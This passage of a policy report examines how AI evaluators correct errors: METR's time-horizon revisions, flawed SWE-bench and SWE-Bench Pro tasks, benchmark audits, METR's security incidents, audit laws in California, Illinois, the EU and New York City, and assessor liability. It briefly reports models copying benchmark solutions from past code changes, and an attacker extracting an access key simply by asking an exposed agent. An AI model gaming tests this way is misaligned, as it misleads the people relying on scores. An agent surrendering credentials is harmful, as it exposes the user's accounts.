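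Most of these adjustments lower the strongest models' 50% horizons. With only the private tasks and a rough allowance for errors in the human times, METR's standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns readers not to put much weight on such figures, and the reasonable alternatives generally stay within its very wide confidence intervals. Still, the corrected figure of 12 hours seems more likely to be too high than too low.

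### New tasks and a warning about high scores

METR had already revised the tasks themselves in January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it changed 53 others. The tasks it removed or changed made up 40% of the original set and generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit.

The revision changed some scores much more than the March correction did. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR says this is because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the chart now measures something slightly different.

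METR labelled the new results version 1.1 and kept version 1.0 available, so readers can compare models on the same tasks. But it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in version 1.0, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

At the same time, METR switched to different software for running the tests, so it ran five models on both systems to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old system, but the switch accounted for a fairly small share of the overall change in scores.

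When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take at least eight hours. Recalculating could not fix this, because the test had too few tasks hard enough for the best models. METR kept to the warning seven weeks later, when it declined to rely on any of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, two of which were far above 16 hours.

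### Wrong answers in widely used tests

Many raters use benchmarks, public tests that other people wrote, so they can end up publishing someone else's mistakes. SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023, shows how hard such mistakes are to remove. It gives a model a description of a problem in open-source software, and the model must write a fix that passes hidden checks. The original version rejected some correct fixes, so OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three software engineers. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

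OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark's problems still contained many errors. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description did not specify, such as the name of a particular function.

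The 59.4% applies to a hard subset, but those 82 problems make up 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI.

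OpenAI retracted that recommendation four and a half months later, on 8 July (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the retraction to an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

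By then, leading models had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If they had failed all 200 tasks on the shorter list, they could not have scored more than 73%, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some checks let incomplete fixes pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

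OpenAI is not a neutral auditor of tests on which its own models compete. But it had recommended this test, so the retraction was at least somewhat embarrassing and therefore more believable.

Tests outside coding also contain errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines parts of two tests that ask models to translate English into formal logic, and reports errors in about 42% of the items in each. When the researchers marked leading models against corrected answers, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points.

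Reviewing every question by hand is expensive, so some researchers use the models' answers to find suspicious ones. Better models should give the official answer to a sound question more often than weaker models do, so if they give it less often, the official answer is probably wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied this idea to 114 models and nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted one curve in which a perfect model would always give the official answer and another in which it never would.

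The second curve fitted better for 874 questions. About 81% of these had a wrong official answer or no single best one. For one, the official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The method also missed roughly 550 faulty questions, about 3% of the other questions. These figures are uncertain because Land and Bikel mostly relied on AI models to decide which official answers were wrong.

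Audits like OpenAI's, which start from questions that good models got wrong, are efficient but mostly find errors that made models look worse. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, acknowledges this problem. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for, so the error rate for the whole test is unknown. On about 95 other questions, a capable system disagreed with the official answer, but the researchers could not prove that answer wrong. They listed these questions and left them unchanged. They also released the original file and a record of every correction, so anyone can see what they changed.

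A tester that rechecks only the answers a developer disputes can miss errors in the developer's favour. Suppose the medicines chatbot's developer disputes the 14 answers that the tester marked as dangerous and proves that four were safe. The reported error rate falls from 0.7% to 0.5%. But if the tester was also wrong about 1% of the other 1,986 answers, which nobody rechecked, about 20 more were dangerous and the true rate is about 1.5%. The tester could detect such errors by also rechecking a random sample of the answers it had marked as safe.

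### Wrong facts, disputed grades and a map

Companies are well placed to spot wrong facts about themselves. According to Wan and colleagues, the Transparency Index team sent companies their scores in 2023 so they could rebut them before publication. In 2025, the team again worked with companies to clarify their practices. Companies have little reason to point out credit they did not deserve, but outsiders can also look for mistakes because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports behind all 13 companies' scores.

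Grades from an expert panel are harder to correct, because there may be no fact that proves them wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lets companies submit evidence through a survey, but its method has no stage for them to review draft grades or appeal. The institute does give an e-mail address for corrections. An appeal could work by giving the same evidence to different experts. If they arrive at the same grade, the company's objection probably reflects a disagreement with the panel rather than an error in the grade.

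Assessors can also change their own judgements, as METR did when Anthropic's replies persuaded it to drop some of its objections to the company's risk reports.

Presentation errors can cause trouble even when every score is right. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates countries, published its 2024 report on 13 June with an inaccurate map beside a passage about activities in Palestine. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, apologised on 22 July in its *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). The centre called the error purely technical and promised to publish a revised report. It gave the page number but did not describe what was wrong with the map, so anyone who had already copied the map could not tell from the statement how to fix it.

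The AI Safety Index has smaller errors of this kind. The July report gives OpenAI's score two different grades and introduces a list of nine companies as "the eight companies". The website has the correct number of companies.

### METR's security incidents

Assessors can also make mistakes that do not affect scores. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year in which its own security had failed.

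In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled them, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server and got the key to METR's access to a developer's public models by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing, the developer had provided the credits for free, and the key had no spending limit.

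A month earlier, METR had published an account of its security controls, which included a list of programs permitted on its computers and monitoring logs from most of its platforms. These controls could do little about an app on a researcher's personal server.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently seeking access to advanced models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. METR took the tool offline during the attacks, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug. METR saw no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

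The public learned of all this on 31 August, more than five months after the first incident began. Much earlier, as part of its response, METR had told the company whose key the attackers stole. It also showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. The account is frank, since METR could easily have left out the part about restoring the faulty tool. METR has since hired a security lead, added spending alerts to keys where it can, and begun reviewing the security of any app a researcher wants to put online.

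### Published correction procedures

The table compares what five raters publish about correcting their scores. "None found" means that we found no such step in the rater's published methods and web pages, and "not checked" means that we did not look for one.

| Rater | Advance review by the rated party | Who decides disputes | Public change log | Open data | Notice to past users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
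| METR (time horizons) | None found | None found | Yes, dated | Code and results, but most tasks are private | None found beyond the log |
| AI Safety Index | None found, though companies can answer a survey first | None found, but there is an e-mail address for corrections | None found | Evidence and survey answers, but not individual grades | None found |
| Transparency Index | Yes, companies can respond to initial scores | Not checked | Not checked | The report behind each company's score | Not checked |
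| Arena | Developers see private results for unreleased versions; otherwise not checked | Not checked | Yes, dated | Ranking code and part of the data | Not checked |
| Artificial Analysis | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Arena has recorded every change to its method in a public log since September 2025, according to its policy from that month (LMArena (2025)). Some entries are more informative than METR's single line about the March mistake. For example, when Arena changed its steerability score in September 2026, it explained in the log what the old score had failed to measure.

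Under its April policy (Arena, 2026), Arena also removes a model from its leaderboard if the public version turns out to differ from the one it tested before release. The model can return after a new evaluation.

Open data helps outsiders find only some errors. Anyone who read METR's code could have noticed the penalty on the slope, but hardly anyone outside METR can notice a badly worded private task. If METR published all its tasks, developers could train their models on them. METR could make such errors easier to find by letting a few outside experts inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

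### Why old scores outlive their corrections

A published correction reaches people who go back to the source, but many people see a score only in a news article, an advertisement or a policy paper. For example, the International AI Safety Report gave policymakers a figure of over two hours for August 2025. That matches METR's original estimate for GPT-5, which METR raised to more than three and a half hours in January 2026. The report's figure was accurate at the time, but anyone who quotes it now is using an outdated estimate.

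Even METR has failed to update every copy of a figure it revised. In early September 2026, the FAQ on its time-horizon page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, although the same page included the revised estimates.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February and corrected the mistake 11 days later. Journalists mostly write about a model when it is new, so the uncorrected figure probably got more attention than the corrected one. The mistake also inflated the time horizons of strong models, which gives their developers a reason to keep the old figures in their marketing.

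Some people also compare figures from before and after a correction without realising it. METR added GPT-5.4 in April, using the corrected method. Comparing that result with the February figure for Opus 4.6 would have made Anthropic's model look better than it should.

Errors in test questions also spread, because people build new tests out of old ones. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question. If the owners of the original test fix a question, each copy stays wrong until someone fixes it too.

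Other raters may also repeat a result in a way that seems to confirm it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs a public dashboard of AI test results, adopted SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its support for the test. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the nonprofit reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was a sensible way to check that it was running the test as OpenAI had. But readers who saw the same score in two places might reasonably have trusted it more, although both scores depended on the same broken tasks.

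People can also copy a number correctly but describe it wrongly. METR's time horizon is the task length at which it expects a model to fail half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR but describes the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete. Updating the figures would not correct that description.

Raters could make old scores easier to recognise by printing a version number and date as part of every score, such as "12 hours (version 1.1, March 2026)". They could also keep old figures online, clearly labelled and linked to the new ones, so that someone who searches for an old number finds the correction. A rater that has a contract with a developer, as Arena has with some of the companies it ranks, could require the developer to update its advertisements within a month of a correction. METR can't require this of most people who quote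 its chart, since anyone can copy a figure from a public website.

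## What legal duties and outside checks bind the assessors?

METR corrected its time-horizon chart voluntarily. As of December 2026, the law lets most assessors handle their errors, conflicts of interest and disclosures as they like, but lawmakers have started to change this. Some laws require companies to be audited, while others regulate auditors even when the audit is voluntary.

People often confuse laws about AI auditors with laws that require developers to be audited. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires developers to get an audit, but the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gave readers the impression that they would now need one.

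| Law | Requires an audit? | Regulates the assessor? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes, through registration | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, if the assessor wants a state designation | Signed; criteria due by May 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly, for the largest developers | Partly | Signed; audits start in January 2028 |
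| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly, for some hiring tools | Barely | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | For some high-risk systems | Yes | In force, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest |

Connecticut has chosen a pilot, and the federal FRONTIER AI Act is still a proposal. The White House accord has no legal force.

Public leaderboards and campaign scorecards appear to fall outside all of these laws. California's rules cover auditors who assess an AI system on behalf of someone else and check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Arena compares the answers of finished products, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies on its own initiative. METR's time-horizon tests appear not to be covered for similar reasons. A METR review of whether Anthropic had followed a safety framework required by California might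 count, but it is unclear whether METR works "on behalf of" anyone when nobody hires it.

Governments have a good reason to leave scorecards unregulated, since licensing them would mean deciding who may criticise AI companies. American free-speech law would probably prevent such licensing anyway. Arena is a harder case because it sells evaluations to companies it ranks, and an accountant in a similar position would face conflict-of-interest rules.

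### California's register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If California required the developer of the medicines chatbot to keep certain safety records, checking the developer's record-keeping system would count as a covered audit, but testing the chatbot with 2,000 dosing questions probably would not.

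Registration is mostly disclosure. An auditor tells the state's Government Operations Agency which laws it audits under, what accreditations it holds, which standards it applies and why it believes its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires the auditor to use competent staff but doesn't set an entrance test.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding:

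- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee from the company it audits does not count by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
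- Individuals may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this rule. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report on the medicines chatbot and apply for a job at its developer a few days later. I think the dropped rule mattered more than the one that survived, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient.

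The auditor's report must state the scope, the results with their supporting documents, suitable remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols within that scope. It must also describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. The auditor must sign and date the report and keep it, along with supporting records, for at least 10 years. Such a report would be a clear improvement on many published evaluations. But the auditor only has to give it to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

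If someone reports a violation, the agency may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The statute sets no fines of its own. It bars auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report them. This matters because few other people will see enough of an audit to complain about it.

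Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates them.

### A voluntary badge for expert assessors

SB 813 adds a second tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which is an auditor that the state designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons including false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity ground might cover incidents like METR's stolen key and exposed database.

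An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the assessor's operations and management are independent of the company. Accenture, which uses Anthropic's coding agent heavily, might have trouble meeting this criterion if it applied for designation to assess Anthropic.

Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, relevant changes in its funding and governance, and changes to its application. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report for five years. The public would learn more about the assessor from these reports, but not necessarily anything about the AI it assessed.

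The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. In July 2026 it still provided for a state AI commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under an earlier definition, an audit assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition covers only internal controls, which can be sound even when the product is dangerous.

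Developers also lost legal protection as the bill changed. The first AI version made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A law-firm overview on Mondaq suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer's case if the auditor had reported the fault that later injured someone and the developer had ignored it.

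### The executive order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to open the auditor register by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The order did not change when registration becomes compulsory, so the register should open 13 months before auditors have to be on it.

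The order also asked for advice on stronger rules, and the state published that advice in November. Under the main change, the state would set baseline standards and AI companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings.

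CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the advisers also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. This is probably the most important proposal for independence, and it resembles the Gujarat trial, where researchers took that choice away from factories. All of these proposals need legislation, and California's lawmakers do not return until 7 December.

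### Illinois requires the audit

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires "large frontier developers" to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, starting in January 2028. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. California and New York also make such companies publish safety frameworks, but Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* notes that neither state requires a yearly outside audit.

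The auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company sets the thresholds. A cautious company could therefore fail its audit for missing one of its many strict commitments, while a careless company could pass because it had promised little.

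Law firms disagree about who will see the full audit reports under Illinois's frontier AI law. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the state will get full reports and the public will get redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says that both will get reports that are "summarized and appropriately redacted". If Hunton is right, state officials may be no better able than the public to judge whether a redaction hides something important.

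The law also sets standards for auditors' expertise and financial independence. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* puts the maximum civil penalty for a developer at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public violation would probably do more harm than the fine.

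### Two systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates notified bodies more thoroughly than other assessors. These are private organisations that national authorities designate to check high-risk systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, may not sell consultancy that compromises this independence, and generally needs liability insurance. Developers can appeal against its decisions, and the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

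But notified bodies will examine only some high-risk systems. Developers of tools for hiring, education or credit scoring will generally check their own compliance. Outside assessment will apply mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already require it, such as many medical devices. The medicines chatbot might need outside assessment if European regulators classed it as a medical device with enough potential for harm. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

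General-purpose models come under different rules. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for a suitable evaluator early enough and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started.

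The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers who do not sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the developer does not choose them. The EU has no equivalent of notified-body designation for the evaluators whom developers choose.

### What happened when New York City required audits

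New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of an audit mandate for AI. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination, but the city set no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool without breaking this law.

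*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, which under the city's rules means roughly that the tool's score outweighs every other factor or can override a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this definition. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is breaking the law.

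Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them. If so, the published audits would be a misleading sample even if every auditor did honest work.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters did not reach the right place.

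The law sets few rules for auditors beyond barring those with close ties to the tool or financial interests in the employer or vendor. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found wide disagreement over who was a legitimate auditor. California's register should help settle that, but its enforcement also starts with a complaint, and hardly anyone will be able to notice a careless AI audit that only the developer has read. A job applicant can at least see when an employer has published no audit.

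Whether the Illinois law applies depends on a developer's computing power and revenue, so developers have less room to decide that they are exempt, which has been a problem in New York. Illinois could avoid another of New York's problems by checking a sample of audits every year without waiting for complaints.

### Who would check the checkers?

Accreditation is the most familiar outside check on assessors. An accreditation body examines an assessor's methods, staff and independence, then re-examines them periodically. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for managing AI. An accredited certifier should have competent auditors and a fair process for complaints.

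The AEF-1 standard is closer to the work of METR and SecureBio. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote it to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. An evaluator could cite it when refusing a two-day test or a contract that lets the developer rewrite the findings. But the standard is voluntary, and the evaluators who wrote it would benefit if governments required developers to meet it.

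*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, favours an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors and help them get access. The closest model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Its staff reported that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, established firms often do inadequate work despite having professional exams, detailed standards and a powerful regulator, none of which AI auditors have yet.

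An AI oversight board could repeat part of each audit it selected, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did. For the medicines chatbot, it could have a different pharmacist mark a random 200 of the 2,000 test answers. For a frontier model, it might rerun a few tests on a stored copy and read the original transcripts. California's 10-year record rule would preserve much of this evidence, but under the statute the agency can request information only after someone has alleged a violation. A board would also need developers to keep old models available, which OpenAI did not do for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

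Someone other than the accrediting board should settle disputes, because the board may be reluctant to admit that it chose a bad assessor. A separate panel could hear developers' complaints that a finding is wrong and assessors' complaints that a redaction hides their main evidence. The panel would need to read the confidential material and publish its decision within weeks, before the model became obsolete. Accredited certifiers must already have appeals against an audit decided by people who did not work on it, but those people usually work for the same certifier.

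### Objections from industry and from critics of industry

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature". It argued at a hearing that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a register would lend credibility to auditors of uneven quality, according to Citizen Portal. That is a real danger, because the law requires auditors to put their registration numbers on their advertisements, and some customers will read the number as a sign of approval. A supporter of the bill replied at the same hearing that businesses depend on audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could create similar confidence. The more modest justification in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee is that the state should know which auditors are reliable in case it later requires audits. I find this more persuasive, provided that the state sets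 real standards before it requires audits.

Cost is a weaker objection to the present laws. The Illinois law covers only very large companies, California caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and SB 813 requires the agency to accept equivalent audits done for other purposes where practicable. The burden could still fall harder on small assessors. A nonprofit with ten staff would need to document its procedures, store records for a decade and pay for better security, while a large accounting firm already does most of this. Regulation could leave developers with fewer assessors to choose from and make each assessor more dependent on a few clients.

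Developers also complain about a patchwork of state laws, though California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold and differ on details such as reporting deadlines. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the result a de facto national framework, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in similar terms. One audit might therefore satisfy several states. International differences may be harder to manage, since dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

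Capture is the most serious objection. The companies know the most about frontier AI, so they will inevitably help write the rules. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, has thirteen authors, including Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce. Their expertise is useful, but both employers have a stake in what the rules require.

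Assessors can come to favour the AI labs they assess without any corruption. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Having the state assign assessors to labs would reduce that pressure, though assessors might then try to please the officials who assign the work. Publishing the reasons for each assignment and the results of repeat checks would make either kind of favouritism easier to spot.

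### When an assessor gets it wrong

Suppose an auditor declares a medicines chatbot's dosing controls sound after checking the wrong version. A hospital buys the chatbot, a patient receives ten times the right dose, and the hospital has to pay compensation.

The auditor might lose its registration or IVO designation, but that would not compensate anyone. The developer could sue for breach of contract if the auditor had promised to check the version on sale, but it might not want to, because the mistake helped it sell the chatbot. Contracts also often cap damages at a sum close to the auditor's fee.

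A hospital that relied on an audit of an AI system but had no contract with the auditor would probably have to claim negligent misrepresentation. California's Supreme Court limited such claims against financial auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Under that ruling, an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, but people it specifically intended to influence with its report may sue over careless false statements. The court worried that auditors would otherwise face enormous claims from people they had never heard of. A hospital named in the audit contract as a buyer who would rely on the report would therefore have a much better case than one that found the report online.

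Physical injury may change the result. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. An injured patient could try a similar argument against a certifier whose badge appeared on the chatbot, but would have to show that they relied on the badge.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test products, but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. The court left liability largely to national law, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Notified bodies that assess AI systems under the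 EU's AI Act could face similar claims.

Raters have much stronger protection in the United States, where courts often treat a rating as an opinion. The software company ZL Technologies sued the research firm Gartner for ranking it poorly. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judges have sometimes treated credit ratings as opinions too, though less readily when an agency gave its rating only to a small group of investors.

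This defence should protect a C+ from the AI Safety Index better than a claim that a company has no policy for protecting whistleblowers, which anyone can check. Arena's scores fall somewhere between the two, because they combine voters' opinions about which answer is better with a factual claim about how Arena counted the votes. Even if Arena misstated how it counted them, a well-known developer suing for defamation would probably have to prove that Arena knew the score was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. A buyer who relied on a free leaderboard would have trouble suing at all.

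Courts do not appear to have decided any of these questions for an AI auditor or rater. California has not yet designated an IVO. SB 813 addresses how an audit affects a case against the developer or user of an AI system, but does not specify when an injured person can sue the auditor.

Broader liability would give assessors a reason to be careful, but also a reason to write vaguer reports or avoid the riskiest models. Liability payments could never cover the damage from the worst incidents. Illinois counts an incident as catastrophic if it seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Even all $71 million of METR's recent funding commitments would cover only about 7% of $1 billion in damage. A regulator that wants to prevent such an incident therefore has to check the assessor's work beforehand.

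## Can one set of criteria judge very different AI systems fairly?

A regulator can check an assessor's work only after someone has decided which criteria the assessor should have applied. In Illinois, auditors will in effect apply different criteria to each large developer, because they will check each one against its own safety framework. The Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index instead each use one list of indicators for every company.

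### The argument for uniform criteria

People who favour uniform criteria usually argue first that AI systems can't be compared or ranked without them. If a tester asks two medicines chatbots different sets of 2,000 dosing questions, a buyer can't tell whether the one with the lower error rate gave better advice or got easier questions.

Fixed rules also limit favouritism. A rater who chooses criteria after seeing the evidence can pick the ones that suit a preferred company, perhaps without noticing. The AI Safety Index has a fixed list of indicators, but its panellists set their own weights and could show similar favouritism through them.

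Finally, developers can't shop for the easiest test if there is only one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that assessors have a reason to be lenient if developers can shop around, as banks did for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. A developer could shop for criteria in the same way, for instance by asking a rater to assess its agent as if it were a chatbot.

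These premises are sound, but they show only that a rater should fix the rules in advance and treat similar systems alike, not that it should use one list for every system. A published rule such as "if anyone can download the model, use test B instead of test A" meets both requirements and gives neither the rater nor the developer a choice of test. Uniform criteria also can't stop a developer from looking for a lenient assessor to apply them.

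### When a shared indicator becomes unfair

Critics of uniform criteria argue that the same indicator can measure different things in different systems. A test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers claim it measures, can therefore be high for one system and low for another. Counting refusals of dangerous requests covers much of what matters about a chatbot that only answers questions. If a hospital's chatbot can also order drugs, the count misses dangerous orders that nobody requested.

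An indicator may also not apply to a system, as when a rater asks how a company watermarks images but the company's model produces only text. Or it may apply to two systems but matter far more in one, since inventing a fact in 2% of answers is a nuisance in a tool that writes birthday messages but unacceptable in one that advises patients.

Defenders of uniform criteria can reply that every developer thinks its product is a special case. A rater that grants every exception could end up with a different test for each of nine companies. An exception therefore needs evidence that the difference between two systems changes what a score means.

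### Downloadable and hosted models

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests and withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw.

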